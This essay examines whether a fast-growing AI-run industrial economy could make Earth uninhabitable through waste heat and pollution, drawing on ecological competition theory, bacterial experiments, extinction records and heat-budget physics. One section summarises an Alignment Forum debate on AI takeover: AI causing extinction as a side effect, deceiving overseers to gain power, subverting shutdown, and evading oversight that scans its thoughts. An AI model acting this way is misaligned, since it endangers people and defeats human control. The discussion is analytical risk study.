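# Waste heat and habitat degradation from rapid AI-driven industrial growth

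## What is the claim, and how does degrading a habitat differ from using up a resource?

One argument about the risks of advanced AI holds that an economy run by AI systems and robots could drive people out through its by-products alone. Such an economy would use electricity and metals but would not need people's food or drinking water. It would still give off heat and pollute the air and rivers, and if it grew large enough, the places where people live could become too hot or too poisonous for them. This harm would be a side effect of production, whereas more familiar worries about AI involve machines that take what people need or attack them.

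The argument usually starts from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Those goals need not be hostile. A system trained to raise factory output would be misaligned if it kept raising output past the point where its developers would have stopped. The heating does not depend on misalignment, though, because a factory warms its surroundings equally whoever runs it.

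The argument also assumes an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories without human labour. Factories today need workers, and the supply of workers grows slowly. If robots could do all the work, each round of output would add to the workforce for the next, and the economy would grow about as fast as the machines could copy themselves. That speed is usually measured by the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. Ten doublings multiply a quantity about a thousandfold.

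Power is the rate of energy use, measured in watts. A large power station delivers about a billion watts. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts, or the output of a thousand such stations, and a petawatt (PW) is a thousand terawatts. The world economy now uses about 20 TW, roughly 2.5 kilowatts per person. Ten doublings would raise the total to about 20 PW.

Ecology can help answer whether by-products could have the effect the argument requires, because ecologists have long studied how one population drives out another.

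### Resources, interference and surroundings

Macmillan's *Competition occurs when individuals experience limited resources*, part of a university ecology textbook, defines a resource as anything an organism consumes or uses that makes its population grow faster when more of it becomes available. For plants that means sunlight, water and soil nutrients, and for animals mostly food, water and space. Temperature, acidity and salinity have large effects on how organisms grow and breed, but organisms do not consume them, so the textbook does not count them as resources, and species do not compete for them.

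A population grows until it is stopped by its limiting resource, the one that is scarcest relative to need. This rule is named after the nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig. When two species depend on the same limiting resource, the one that can survive on less of it displaces the other. The ecologist David Tilman and colleagues published data in 1981 that show this in diatoms, microscopic algae that build glass shells out of silica. Grown alone, the diatom *Asterionella* multiplied until it had reduced the silica in the water to 1 micromolar (a measure of concentration). *Synedra*, also grown alone, reduced it to 0.4 micromolar, which is too little for *Asterionella* to live on. When the two shared a container, *Synedra* persisted and *Asterionella* died out.

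This is resource competition (also called exploitation competition), in which one population harms another by using up something both need. Hundreds of similar experiments support the competitive exclusion principle, the rule that two species cannot coexist indefinitely when the same resource limits both. The principle does not imply that populations with different limits can coexist, so it is no assurance that people, whom food and water would limit, could coexist with machines, which electricity would limit.

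Liebig's rule is also a simplification. Researchers grew small balsam, an English woodland plant, under different amounts of light and fertiliser. Extra light helped only a little in poor soil, and extra fertiliser helped only a little in dim light, but the two together raised growth by much more than the sum of the separate gains. A plant that had both and then lost one would lose most of the benefit of the other. A farm that lost its water could likewise lose most of the benefit of its soil.

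Populations can also harm each other directly, which ecologists call interference competition. Macmillan's *Summary of Chapter Concepts* describes one species defending a resource so that others cannot get at it, and includes aggression and allelopathy, the poisoning of neighbours by plants and other organisms. *Experimental Evolution of Interference Competition*, which studies bacterial toxins among other things, notes that producing a weapon is a burden, so it should evolve only where the benefit of removing rivals outweighs that burden. Waste heat needs no such benefit, because machines give it off just by running and avoiding it would take effort.

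Finally, habitat degradation means that one population harms another by changing its surroundings, whether or not the two need the same resources. It is the harmful side of ecosystem engineering, the very common process in which organisms reshape the places they live in. The standard example is the beaver, which fells trees and dams streams. A beaver pond drowns some plants and creates a home for others, and neither effect has much to do with what beavers eat.

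These categories come from work on organisms, but applying them to an economy is more reasonable than it may seem. *Resource competition and technological diversity* already applies the distinction between direct interference and resource competition to firms, treating factors of production as the equivalent of food.

### Four hard cases

Two populations were competing if one now has what the other lost and is using it to grow, but if nobody has it, the habitat got worse.

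A tall tree competes with the saplings below it by catching and using sunlight that would have reached them. Sources disagree about which type of competition this is. NC State's *Competition* classifies overgrowth as pre-emptive competition, in which one organism occupies a space and so keeps others from establishing themselves, while *Experimental Evolution of Interference Competition* classifies it as interference. Solar panels over a wheat field likewise use light that the wheat would have used. If smoke dims the field by the same amount, the wheat loses just as much light, but nobody gains any.

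Land is a resource by any of these definitions. Barnacles and mussels compete for bare rock, where space opens up only when an occupant dies or leaves. *Feeding the fever* (Borer, Kendig and Holt, 2023) adopts Tilman's broad definition of consumption, which includes any use that leaves less for another organism, and gives taking up space as an example. So a robot factory built on a farm competes with the farmer for land, even if nobody considered the farmer. If the factory's effluent ruins the fields downstream, that is degradation. By this definition, much of what conservationists call habitat loss is competition for space.

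The Macmillan textbook uses oxygen as an example of a resource that does not limit anyone, because all land animals need it but would run short of food long before they had breathed enough of it to matter. Machines that burned fuel in air would draw on the same stock as people, and something else would probably run out first for them too. But if an AI system stripped the oxygen from the air because it rusts equipment, that would be an extreme case of degradation. People would lose something they consume with every breath, while the machines would have no use for oxygen and would do better with less, so for them it does not meet the first half of the definition of a resource.

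Releasing heat seems the simplest of the four, because temperature is not a resource and a machine that warms the air takes nothing away to use elsewhere.

### Is a polluter using up a shared sink?

A good objection to that last verdict is that the machines did get somewhere to put their heat. Earth sheds heat by radiating it to space, and it can shed only a limited amount at any temperature people can bear. Every terawatt the machines release uses part of that capacity. On Tilman's broad definition of consumption, this looks a lot like using up a resource, and the same reasoning applies to a river's ability to dilute sewage or the air's ability to carry off fumes.

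The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the classic version of this idea in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, which Hardin scores at nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. Everyone therefore adds animals until the pasture fails. Hardin wrote that pollution is the same problem in reverse, because people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. His examples included heat wastes in water. The polluter's share of the damage is smaller than the cost of cleaning up, so he does not clean up.

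Ecological theory has moved in the same direction. In *Competitive Exclusion and Limiting Similarity*, Meszena, Gyllenberg and colleagues (2005) analysed coexistence in terms of regulating factors, a more general notion than the resources of older theory. A factor regulates a population when the population's size affects the factor and the factor in turn affects the population's growth. Both food and predators can meet this definition. Two prey species that share a predator can limit each other's numbers as if they were competing for food, because each feeds the predator that eats the other. A sink that fills with a population's waste can be a regulating factor too.

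The objection is therefore right as a matter of accounting, and it is correct to describe waste heat as competition for Earth's cooling capacity. But two points still hold.

Populations that need none of the same resources can still come into conflict if the outputs of one, such as waste heat, degrade the other's habitat. Comparing only what people and machines take in would miss this conflict. It would show little overlap and suggest that they could live side by side.

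The other difference that remains is what stops the growth. *Synedra* cannot multiply without limit in a jar of silica because it uses up the silica it needs, though *Asterionella* is gone by then. Pollution limits a polluter's growth in this way only if it harms the polluter too. Temperature is a regulating factor for people at levels where it may not yet be one for machines. If both failed at about the same temperature, the machines' growth would slow at roughly the point where people began to suffer. If machines can tolerate far more heat than people can, the heat itself will not slow their growth in time to protect people.

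By Hardin's arithmetic, each of a hundred equal herdsmen bears a hundredth of the damage he does, which is too little to restrain him but still gives him a stake in a general rule. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of the people affected. A polluter that bears none of the damage, however large it grows, has no reason of its own to agree to such a rule. Hardin also noticed that property protects a pasture tolerably well but does little against pollution, because nobody can readily fence the air and water. People could therefore keep legal title to every farm on Earth without being protected from the heat.

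### Wentworth's argument from side effects

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022), posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for technical work on AI safety. Some researchers hope to read an AI system's reasoning and raise the alarm if it contains a plan to kill people. Wentworth objected that a lethal system might contain no such plan, since it could kill people as a side effect of whatever else it was doing.

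Wentworth's analogy was the Hawaii chaff flower, a shrub of sandy shores in the Northwestern Hawaiian Islands. Nobody set out to destroy it, and Wentworth supposed that the people building nearby hardly thought about it. Botanists last saw it in 1964, after housing, commercial and military construction and the arrival of foreign species. Kew's plant database entry, *Achyranthes splendens var. atollensis (H.St.John) Govaerts*, classifies it as a variety rather than a separate species and lists it as "extinct".

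Wentworth then generalised, guessing that more than 99% of the extinctions people cause come from changing a species' environment a great deal without trying to keep the species alive. His examples were DDT, deforestation, construction and the introduction of new predators, competitors and parasites. People have also hunted some species to extinction, because the animals were a threat or because hunting was profitable. His guess could be tested against the record of extinctions. If the pattern carries over to AI, he argued, the danger comes from a system "doing some big thing" that happens to alter the environment. His candidates were self-copying machines, waste heat from computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible), the removal of oxygen to prevent rust and fires, and even the design of a fusion power generator, though he did not say how the generator would cause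 harm. An overseer could not catch any of this by looking for hostile thoughts, and would have to work out independently what a very complicated plan would do to the world.

In this argument, a "side effect" is harm that nobody aimed at, whether it comes from degrading a habitat or using up a resource. The chaff flower grew on ground that people built on, so at least part of the harm to it came from competition for space. Clearing forest for farmland also takes space, whereas DDT degrades the habitat. Among the possible side effects of AI, heat and the loss of oxygen are degradation, but self-copying machines might well do their damage by taking land and materials. Even if the 99% figure were exactly right, it would not give the share of extinctions caused by degradation rather than by using up resources.

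The main objection in the comments came from a user named Buck and concerned how an AI system would gain power. Buck argued that people do not want an AI system to take control and will watch for signs of it. If they miss the signs, the most likely reason is that the system is working to hide them, which requires it to think about what people will notice. Buck agreed that a powerful enough system could ignore resistance altogether, as someone building a house can ignore an organised colony of ants, but thought this much less likely than a takeover by deliberate deception. To Buck, the post seemed to conflate two claims. Buck thought it mostly right that an AI system would kill people because they stood in the way of something it wanted, but probably false that it would gain power as an accidental by-product of doing something else.

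Kaj_Sotala argued that a system smart enough to overcome human resistance succeeds only if it applies its intelligence to that problem. People influence the world so much, and are the source of so many useful things, that a superintelligence could hardly plan a takeover without considering them. Rohin Shah added that while a system runs on computers that people can switch off, it has to reject the easy plans that would give it away, such as asking for more resources. At some point, then, it must have taken into account that people might switch it off.

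Wentworth accepted that this was the crux, at least as Buck had put it. He expected advanced AI to be so much more capable than people that it would have little reason to pay attention to them. He compared the situation to a policy dispute between himself and a few dozen people with IQs around 85. They might manage a small protest, but he would ignore it and persuade the one or two officials who mattered. He told Kaj_Sotala that people would react strongly if an AI system tried to replace the President, but that it would have no need to. It could gain control over physical outcomes that most people never track, and nobody would recognise this as a takeover.

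That reply is weaker for waste heat than for most of his examples. An industrial build-out large enough to warm the planet would be about the most conspicuous project in history, and people would feel the warming before it killed them. So the commenters' objection is strong on how an AI system could come to run that much industry against people's wishes, but weaker on what would happen after that, as Buck concedes in his ant example.

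Another commenter, Donald Hobson, disputed the idea that the system would not notice. He argued that a superhuman AI should be very good at tracking the consequences of its actions, and that human extinction would be among the consequences of removing the oxygen. Wentworth replied "Lazy data structures", a reference to programs that compute a value only when it is needed. Hobson answered that a system would still have to consider extinction at least once to find out whether it mattered to its goals.

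A comment by leogao distinguishes three ways an AI system might cause extinction. It might do so on purpose, for instance to prevent its own shutdown. It might foresee extinction as a side effect and not care. Or it might fail to foresee it, either through negligence, the category in which leogao put the chaff flower, or despite its best efforts. If the system foresees the harm, people could in principle find out by getting it to report honestly what it expects, a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge. But a system that knew people would shut it down on hearing the answer would have a reason to subvert the shutdown, or to favour plans whose dangers it could not itself see.

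Waste heat would almost certainly be a foreseen harm, because the calculation is easy and a system able to run an economy of many petawatts could do it. The chaff flower is therefore a poor model for waste heat, since the builders on those islands may never have known what they were destroying. But an AI system in control could foresee the harm and still cause it. Whether it held back would depend on its goals and on how much heat its own machines can stand.

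## How often does one species drive out another by changing its surroundings?

In theory, a polluter's by-products can drive out a population that shares no resource with it. An illustrative model with two equations shows the condition for this, but its numbers do not describe any real population.

### A model in which the populations share nothing

Suppose that a population M lives on a resource nobody else uses. Its members give off a stressor, such as heat, acid or a poison, and H is the amount of that stressor in the surroundings. M adds to H at the rate cM, where c is the emission per member. The stressor also fades at the rate k, because heat escapes and many poisons break down:

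dH/dt = cM − kH

If M stays constant, H settles at cM/k, where the two terms cancel. Doubling M or halving k, the rate at which the stressor fades, doubles this level.

A second population, N, lives nearby on food that M has no use for. When N is rare it has plenty to eat and grows at the rate b. The stressor takes away mH of that growth, where m measures how sensitive N is:

dN/dt = N(b − mH)

N shrinks if mH is larger than b. With H at cM/k, this happens when

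cM/k > b/m

The ratio b/m measures N's tolerance, the highest level of the stressor it can withstand. More food would not raise this limit, because b is already N's growth rate with all the food it can use. Crowding would only slow N's growth further, so if N cannot grow when it is rare, it dies out from any starting size.

For example, suppose N grows by at most 2% a year (b = 0.02) and each unit of the stressor lowers that growth by one percentage point (m = 0.01). N can then tolerate 2 units. If c is 0.1 and k is 0.5, the stressor settles at a fifth of M, so N starts to shrink when M passes 10. If M's own resource lets it reach 50, the stressor settles at 10 units and N shrinks by 8% a year, halving about every nine years.

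So far the stressor does M no harm. Now let M lose sH of its growth. M grows at the rate r when rare, and its resource stops it at size L:

dM/dt = M[r(1 − M/L) − sH]

M's tolerance, by the same reasoning as N's, is r/s. Setting the rates of change of M and H to zero gives the level at which the stressor settles:

H = (cL/k) / (1 + (s/r)(cL/k))

The term cL/k is the stressor level M would cause if it were immune. However large cL/k becomes, the actual level H stays below r/s, M's own tolerance, because M's growth stalls as H approaches it. N is safe if it can withstand more than r/s, but if it can withstand less, it dies out once M has a large enough resource, and M carries on at a reduced size. The winner is the population that can live with the most stressor, just as the winner in the silica experiment was the diatom that could live on the least silica.

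A fast-growing polluter can outlast a slow-growing neighbour even if the pollution harms each of its members more, because its growth makes up for the losses. Suppose M grows at 50% a year (r = 0.5) and is five times as sensitive as N to each unit of the stressor (s = 0.05). M can withstand 10 units, while N can withstand only 2. The stressor settles at 5 units, M falls to half its former size, and N dies out. N would survive only if M were more than twenty times as sensitive as N (s above 0.2), which would keep the stressor below 2 units.

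A stressor that never fades is worse for both species. With k at zero, H rises as long as any of M is alive, so M eventually poisons itself. While M has plenty of food, dividing one equation by the other gives dM/dH = (r − sH)/c. M therefore grows until H reaches r/s, then shrinks. Since M started small, it falls back to zero when H is about 2r/s. The stressor can thus reach up to twice the level M tolerates and then stay there, so it can also kill a neighbour somewhat hardier than M. Heat fades because a warmer planet radiates more, but some chemicals hardly fade.

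The model leaves out places where the stressor is weak, the chance that N adapts, and any effort by M to emit less, each of which could save N.

### Bacteria that change the acidity around them

Ratzke and Gore (2018), in *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, built a similar model of bacteria and tested it in the laboratory. Their stressor is pH, the scale of acidity on which 7 is neutral and lower numbers are more acidic. Each species has its own population limit, so the two do not compete for food and affect each other only through pH. A species grows fastest at its preferred pH, and its growth rate falls along a bell curve on either side. The model then subtracts a death rate. With the values they used (a curve width of 4 and a death rate of half the peak growth rate, on a pH scale from 0 to 10), a species grows only while the pH is within about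 4.7 units of its optimum.

Ratzke and Gore's model differs from the illustration above in two ways. Bacteria can raise or lower the acidity, so a species can improve its surroundings as well as spoil them. The acidity also doesn't recover on its own, which corresponds to setting k to zero. Ratzke and Gore regard the model's results as qualitative.

Researchers first grew 119 strains of soil bacteria, taken from a single grain of soil weighing about a milligram, in a broth containing 1% glucose and 0.8% urea. Nearly all the strains changed the pH. Bacteria that break down glucose can make acids, and those that break down urea make ammonia, which is alkaline. For the main experiments the researchers chose four laboratory species that differ in whether they make their surroundings more acid or more alkaline, and in which of those conditions suits them better. *Lactobacillus plantarum* makes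 its surroundings more acid and prefers acid conditions. *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* makes them alkaline and prefers alkaline conditions. *Pseudomonas veronii* makes them alkaline but does better in acid, and *Serratia marcescens* makes them acid but tolerates alkaline conditions better.

*Lactobacillus* and *Corynebacterium* provide the clearest case of mutual degradation. Ratzke and Gore mixed them in eight proportions, from 1% of one species to 99%, and every day moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh broth. Whichever species was abundant at the start drove the other extinct. When they left out the glucose and urea, the pH did not change and the two species coexisted.

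The two species ate from the same broth, so they could have competed for food. But competition for one limiting food would normally favour the same species whatever the starting numbers, whereas here the winner depended on which species set the acidity. The species could also coexist once the acidity stopped changing, which again points to acidity as the cause.

*Pseudomonas* makes its surroundings too alkaline for itself. When grown with *Lactobacillus*, which cannot tolerate alkaline conditions either, it killed both populations. Ratzke and Gore called this extended suicide, noting that such terms only label outcomes and do not imply that bacteria intend anything. Adding buffer, a phosphate salt that slows changes in acidity, saved *Pseudomonas* but not *Lactobacillus*. This matches the illustration's result when the polluter is the hardier population, in which a milder stressor spares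 the polluter but still removes its neighbour.

A species could also help a neighbour by changing their surroundings. In broth that began at pH 10.2, *Lactobacillus* survived only if *Serratia* was there to acidify it. *Serratia* could also keep *Pseudomonas* alive by offsetting the change in pH that *Pseudomonas* caused. The researchers looked for a pair in which each species would kill itself when grown alone but both would survive together, and found none. Their model had suggested that such pairs would be rare.

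*Ecological suicide in microbes* (Ratzke, Denk and Gore, 2018) shows that the soil bacterium *Paenibacillus* can kill off its own population by acidifying its surroundings. Starting from neutral broth with 1% glucose, the bacteria multiplied and lowered the pH to about 4, which is lethal to them. After 24 hours, the researchers could grow no colonies from the culture. Raising the buffer concentration from 10 to 14 millimolar slowed the dying, and 100 millimolar prevented it, so the acid was the cause of death. At 26 millimolar, cultures survived only if they started sparse. When the researchers moved a hundredth of such a culture to fresh broth every day, its numbers swung up and down, because a dense start tended to leave few survivors, and the sparse culture that followed tended to leave many.

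More sugar was worse for the bacteria, because they multiplied further and made more acid. Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt saved them by holding their numbers down.

Ratzke and colleagues speculate that natural selection does not remove bacteria that kill themselves with their own acid because a cell that burns glucose quickly gains an advantage over slower neighbours, while the whole population shares the acid. Hardin described the same incentive among herders who share a pasture. Several species of *Burkholderia* avoid killing themselves by sensing how crowded they are through chemical signals and changing their metabolism in time. Mutants that lack the signalling system die by a form of ecological suicide.

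It is harder to say how common this is. Of the 119 soil strains, Ratzke and colleagues tested those that changed the pH most. Among the 21 whose results they plotted, 5 died with little buffer but grew with more, 4 grew more slowly with little buffer, 11 were unaffected, and 1 did better. So about a quarter of the strongest pH-changers killed themselves, but only about 4% of the original collection. The experiments took place in small closed wells with plenty of sugar. In soil, water can carry acid away and other species can neutralise it, although the researchers found that the soil itself resisted changes in acidity slightly less than their broth did.

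Other laboratory work supports this. In *Two-tiered mutualism improves survival and competitiveness of cross-feeding soil bacteria*, a strain of *Bacillus* grown on glucose nearly died out within two days as the pH fell from 7.0 to 4.1. A *Delftia* strain grown alongside it held the pH near 7.9 and kept it alive. *Systematic profiling of growth interactions in human gut microbiome species* covers more than 1,200 pairings in which one gut bacterium grew in broth that another had already used. The acidity of the used broth predicted how well the newcomer grew, with a correlation of 0.54, so it accounts for about 30% of the variation. Acid may not explain all of that share, because a strain that made a lot of acid had probably also eaten a lot of the food.

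### The rise of oxygen

The largest known change that organisms have made to their surroundings is the addition of oxygen to the air. The atmosphere held almost none until about 2.4 billion years ago. Cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water, release oxygen as waste, and it eventually began to build up. Geologists call this the Great Oxidation Event. The main evidence is a pattern of sulphur isotopes that forms only in air nearly free of oxygen. The pattern appears in rocks from before the event but is missing from later ones.

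The stressor model fits the early stages fairly well. Volcanic gases and iron dissolved in the sea reacted with oxygen and removed it, so the level in the air could stay low even while cyanobacteria were producing it. Geologists disagree about how long this lasted, with estimates for the first oxygen-producing microbes ranging from shortly before the Great Oxidation Event to hundreds of millions of years before it.

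Oxygen poisons many microbes that evolved without it, because it forms reactive molecules that damage cells. The first rise in oxygen may have caused a mass extinction, as popular accounts often say, but microbes leave few fossils, so nobody can count the kinds that disappeared. Oxygen probably reached only a small fraction of today's level, and it rose slowly enough for many lineages to adapt. Some came to depend on it. Oxygen may also have destroyed much of the methane that was keeping the planet warm and so helped to cause the severe glaciations of that period, but the dates are too uncertain to establish which came first.

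Oxygen from cyanobacteria drove microbes that cannot tolerate it from the open surface, but they still live where it does not reach, in mud, deep water and the guts of animals. Cyanobacteria were closest to the source and must have had some protection against their own waste, so the more tolerant population did keep the surface. The case is good evidence that a by-product can change a whole planet and exclude organisms from most of it, but weaker evidence that a by-product makes organisms extinct.

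### Extinct species and the 99% guess

The Red List, a database kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), records the likely causes of known extinctions. We can use it to roughly check Wentworth's guess that more than 99% of human-caused extinctions come from changing a species' environment without trying to keep the species alive.

Alien species are species that people have moved to places where they did not live before. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* lists them among the causes of 261 of 782 animal extinctions (a third) and 39 of 153 plant extinctions (a quarter). This makes them the most frequent cause, ahead of hunting, harvesting and agriculture. Wentworth's list included introduced species, so these extinctions support his view.

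Wentworth's guess of 99% is too high, because hunting caused more than 1% of those 935 extinctions, or about nine species. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* names hunting and trapping as one of three major causes of recent bird extinctions, along with alien species and unsustainable agriculture. The Royal Society's *Past and future decline and extinction of species* puts the number of bird species known or presumed extinct since 1500 at 181, so a major cause among birds alone very likely accounts for more than nine species. Hunting's share is higher at sea. *Marine conservation palaeobiology* lists only 20 extinct marine and brackish-water species, and attributes the loss of the larger vertebrates among them, such as Steller's sea cow, to overhunting. Since hunting ranks behind alien species overall, it probably played a part in fewer than a third of all known extinctions,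 so a large majority would still fit Wentworth's claim.

He could reply that hunters usually wanted meat, feathers or fur rather than extinction, so extinction was a side effect of hunting too. Counting it that way would bring the figure much closer to 99%, but it would weaken the analogy with an AI system that never thinks about people, because hunters think about their prey a good deal.

His condition that nobody tried to keep the species alive matters, because a species in the way of human activity has much better prospects when someone tries to save it. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) reports on Penny Langhammer and colleagues' review of 665 conservation trials, in which about two-thirds of the interventions improved the state of biodiversity or slowed its decline. Removing invasive species from islands was among the most effective interventions.

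Most species face several threats at once, so a listed cause of an extinction is often not the only one. The Wildlife Society's *Invasives are the primary cause of global extinctions in past five centuries* reports that alien species were the only cause of 42% of the roughly 300 extinctions they contributed to. *Threatened by invasive species*, on the German extinction website Artensterben, describes another analysis of the Red List, in which alien species contributed to 338 of 981 extinctions but were the main cause of only 84, a quarter of those 338. Peh and Bird note in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction* that researchers still disagree about how much alien species matter worldwide. One threat can also worsen another. *Circling the drain* gives the example of rainforest in Veracruz, Mexico, where clearing shrinks the habitat of large mammals and gives poachers access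 to those that remain.

The records are also incomplete. According to Mongabay, only about 7.5% of known plant and animal species have been formally assessed, and the Royal Society considers the true losses of plants and invertebrates certain to be far higher than the known ones. A snail or insect that died out when a marsh was drained is much less likely to be recorded than a large bird hunted to extinction. The missing extinctions therefore probably support Wentworth's position.

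### How alien species kill

Alien species have contributed to many bird extinctions, but more often by eating the birds than by degrading their habitat. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* counts 152 extinct birds (82 species and 70 subspecies) that alien species helped to wipe out. Predation contributed to 117 of these losses, habitat degradation to 31 (about one in five), disease to 29 and competition to 6 (one in 25). The numbers add up to more than 152 because some birds were affected in several ways.

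*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* concludes from observations of plants, mammals, insects and other groups that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to cause extinctions. It attributes this to island species having little experience of mammals that hunt or graze and nowhere to escape to.

Plants are a good place to look for slow exclusion, because they cannot eat one another and many alter the soil, light and fire around them. Yet *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* found no conclusive case in which alien plants alone had made a native plant extinct. On the Red List, alien plants are among the causes of extinction for five plants. Of 196 species threatened by alien plants, 104 have them as a main threat and only 17 have no other recorded threat. Alien plants do harm native plants, but extinction usually takes other threats as well, or more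 time than has passed so far.

*Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes research by Kristen Saban and John Wiens of the University of Arizona on 912 plant and animal extinctions over the past 500 years. Most were of species that lived only on islands, where alien species were the most frequent cause. On continents the main cause was habitat loss, and Mongabay reports that three-quarters of the continental extinctions were in rivers and lakes. CREAF (2026), an ecological research centre in Catalonia, reports that Rodrigues, in the Indian Ocean, has lost all of its native reptiles and Hawaii has lost 70% of its land birds.

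Among the drivers of extinction, climate change is the closest to waste heat. Saban and Wiens found no evidence that it had increased extinctions in the past 200 years. Mongabay's account of the study repeats this finding but also lists climate change among the causes that have grown. Wiens takes little comfort from the result because he expects future threats to differ from past ones.

### Species under threat now

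Saban and Wiens compared the 912 extinctions with the threat levels of 163,000 IUCN-assessed species. Most of the extinct species were island molluscs and vertebrates driven to extinction by alien species. Most of the threatened species live on the mainland and are at risk from habitat destruction. Extinctions from alien species and overharvesting have become less frequent over time, while those from habitat loss have become more frequent.

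An earlier analysis gave more weight to hunting and harvesting. Sean Maxwell and colleagues examined 8,688 species on the Red List and found that the two dominant threats were overharvesting and the conversion of habitat to farmland, according to the University of Queensland's *Guns, nets and bulldozers driving species loss* (2016). Overharvesting, which includes logging and fishing as well as hunting, affected 72% of the species (6,241). Counts of this sort include every threat that affects a species, not only the one most likely to drive it extinct, so 72% is not the share of species that overharvesting would eliminate.

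Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing causes directly. They screened 45,162 studies and used 163 that had measured the effects of at least two of five causes in the same setting. Changes in the use of land and sea ranked first, mainly through the spread and intensification of farming. Direct exploitation, mostly fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade, ranked second, but the gap between the two was not statistically significant. Pollution ranked third. Climate change and alien species ranked significantly below the top two.

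The ranking of causes varied by setting. At sea, exploitation came first and climate change second. In fresh water, land use came first and pollution second, though the differences between causes there were too small to rule out chance. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall ranking. The ranking also depended on what researchers measured. Climate change ranked last as a cause of change in population size but first as a cause of change in which species live together. Heating can thus change the mix of species in a community before it wipes them out. Almost all of this evidence concerns the decades since 1970, and it covers many forms of decline, not only extinction.

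The global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, ranks the same two causes highest. According to Science News' *1 million species are under threat*, the assessment found that habitat loss is the greatest threat on land, where people have severely altered about 75% of the surface, and overexploitation is the greatest threat at sea. The two findings are not independent, because Jaureguiberry and colleagues did their review as part of that assessment.

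### How far the causes match consuming and degrading

Conservationists classify the causes of species loss by human activity, while ecologists classify competition by how one species harms another, so the two sets of categories only partly overlap.

| Cause in the databases | What usually happens | Nearest ecological category |
|---|---|---|
| Change in land and sea use | People occupy or convert the space | Resource competition for space, with degradation around the edges |
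| Hunting, fishing, logging | People take the organisms themselves | Predation, with degradation for species that lived in the felled trees |
| Alien species | Introduced animals eat the natives, and some graze or spread disease | Mostly predation, with some degradation |
| Pollution and climate change | The surroundings become less habitable | Habitat degradation |

Habitat loss, the biggest current threat on land, is the hardest to classify as consuming resources or degrading surroundings. Clearing a forest for a soybean field is competition for space, like building the robot factory on a farm. But a farmer who drains a wetland also lowers the water in the marsh next door, which doesn't benefit him, and the databases put both losses under the same heading. No published count separates them. Predation fits neither category because the predator consumes the victim itself.

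Pollution and climate change are the clearest examples of habitat degradation, but neither has been the leading cause of past extinctions or of threats to species today. People have mostly removed other species by taking their space, killing them, or introducing animals that killed them.

That record is a poor guide to the effects of a polluter hardier than people. In the model above, the stressor cannot rise beyond what the polluter itself tolerates. People breathe the air they pollute and drink from many of the rivers, so they have been the first to complain about smoke and sewage, and they have often acted before other species were gone. Under the model, one would expect few extinctions from pollution alone when the polluter is about as sensitive as its neighbours. Fresh water fits this reading, since a town can send its waste downstream and escape most of the harm, and pollution ranks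 higher there than on land. Dams and water extraction also damage rivers, so the pattern is only suggestive. A population of machines could tolerate much more heat, acid and foul air than people can, and none of the extinctions of the past 500 years involved a polluter like that.

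## At what scale of energy use does Earth's heat budget bind?

Machines that tolerate more heat than people could keep warming Earth after it became uninhabitable for people. The energy use needed to reach that point depends on how much each petawatt warms the planet and how much warming people can tolerate. Physicists worked out the basic relation between energy use and warming decades ago, but its simple form breaks down somewhere below about 20 PW. Estimates of how much warming people can tolerate vary considerably, so the heat limit ranges from roughly 100 times today's energy use, where the hottest inhabited places would become deadly, to about 600 times, where the climate might no longer have a stable temperature.

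### Why used energy ends as heat

A coal-fired power station turns more than half of the coal's energy into heat on site and sends out the rest as electricity. Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, traced what happens to that electricity. Wires lose a little of it as heat, and motors produce heat through friction. Walls, ground and air absorb the light from lamps. Even with an LED, they estimated, 99.9% of the light never leaves the planet. Computers do almost no mechanical work, so practically all the electricity they draw comes out as warm air or warm water.

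UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page from an American atmospheric research organisation, attributes this to the second law of thermodynamics, the tendency of energy to become less ordered. Better engineering gets more work out of each joule, but the joule still ends up as heat.

Some energy is stored in materials before it becomes heat. Smelting stores about 7 megajoules in each kilogram of iron, which the iron releases as heat when it rusts. The iron smelted each year stores one or two per cent of the world's annual energy use. An economy that was building very fast would store some of its energy this way, but far too little to change its total waste heat significantly.

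The amount of heat added depends on the energy source. Using coal, uranium or fusion fuel releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it is new heat. Solar panels mostly absorb sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add less. The figures in this section are for heat from fuel.

Machines can pass their heat to air or water, but Earth is surrounded by almost empty space, so it can lose much heat only by radiating infrared light. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Absolute temperature is measured in kelvin (K) from absolute zero, and a change of 1 K equals a change of 1 °C. Earth's surface averages about 288 K, or 15 °C. If it warmed by 1%, or about 3 K, it would radiate about 4% more.

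So under a steady supply of extra heat, the planet warms only until it radiates that heat as fast as it arrives. The stressor levelled off in the same way in the two-equation model of a polluter and its neighbour. Infrared radiation corresponds to the fading rate in that model.

### Early versions of the argument

In 1964 TIME reported an argument that the British physicist John Fremlin had made in *New Scientist*. Fremlin assumed that people would solve every food shortage, first by exterminating land wildlife and giving up meat, later by warming the poles with mirrors in orbit and making food from minerals and waste, including corpses. Heat would eventually stop population growth. With 60 million billion people, 120 to the square metre in 2,000-storey buildings, Earth's outer skin would glow orange-red. This is plausible, since a resting person gives off about 100 watts, so the bodies alone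 would release 12 kilowatts per square metre, about 50 times the sunlight that Earth absorbs. TIME took him to be half joking, but heat would indeed still limit growth after technology had removed the other constraints.

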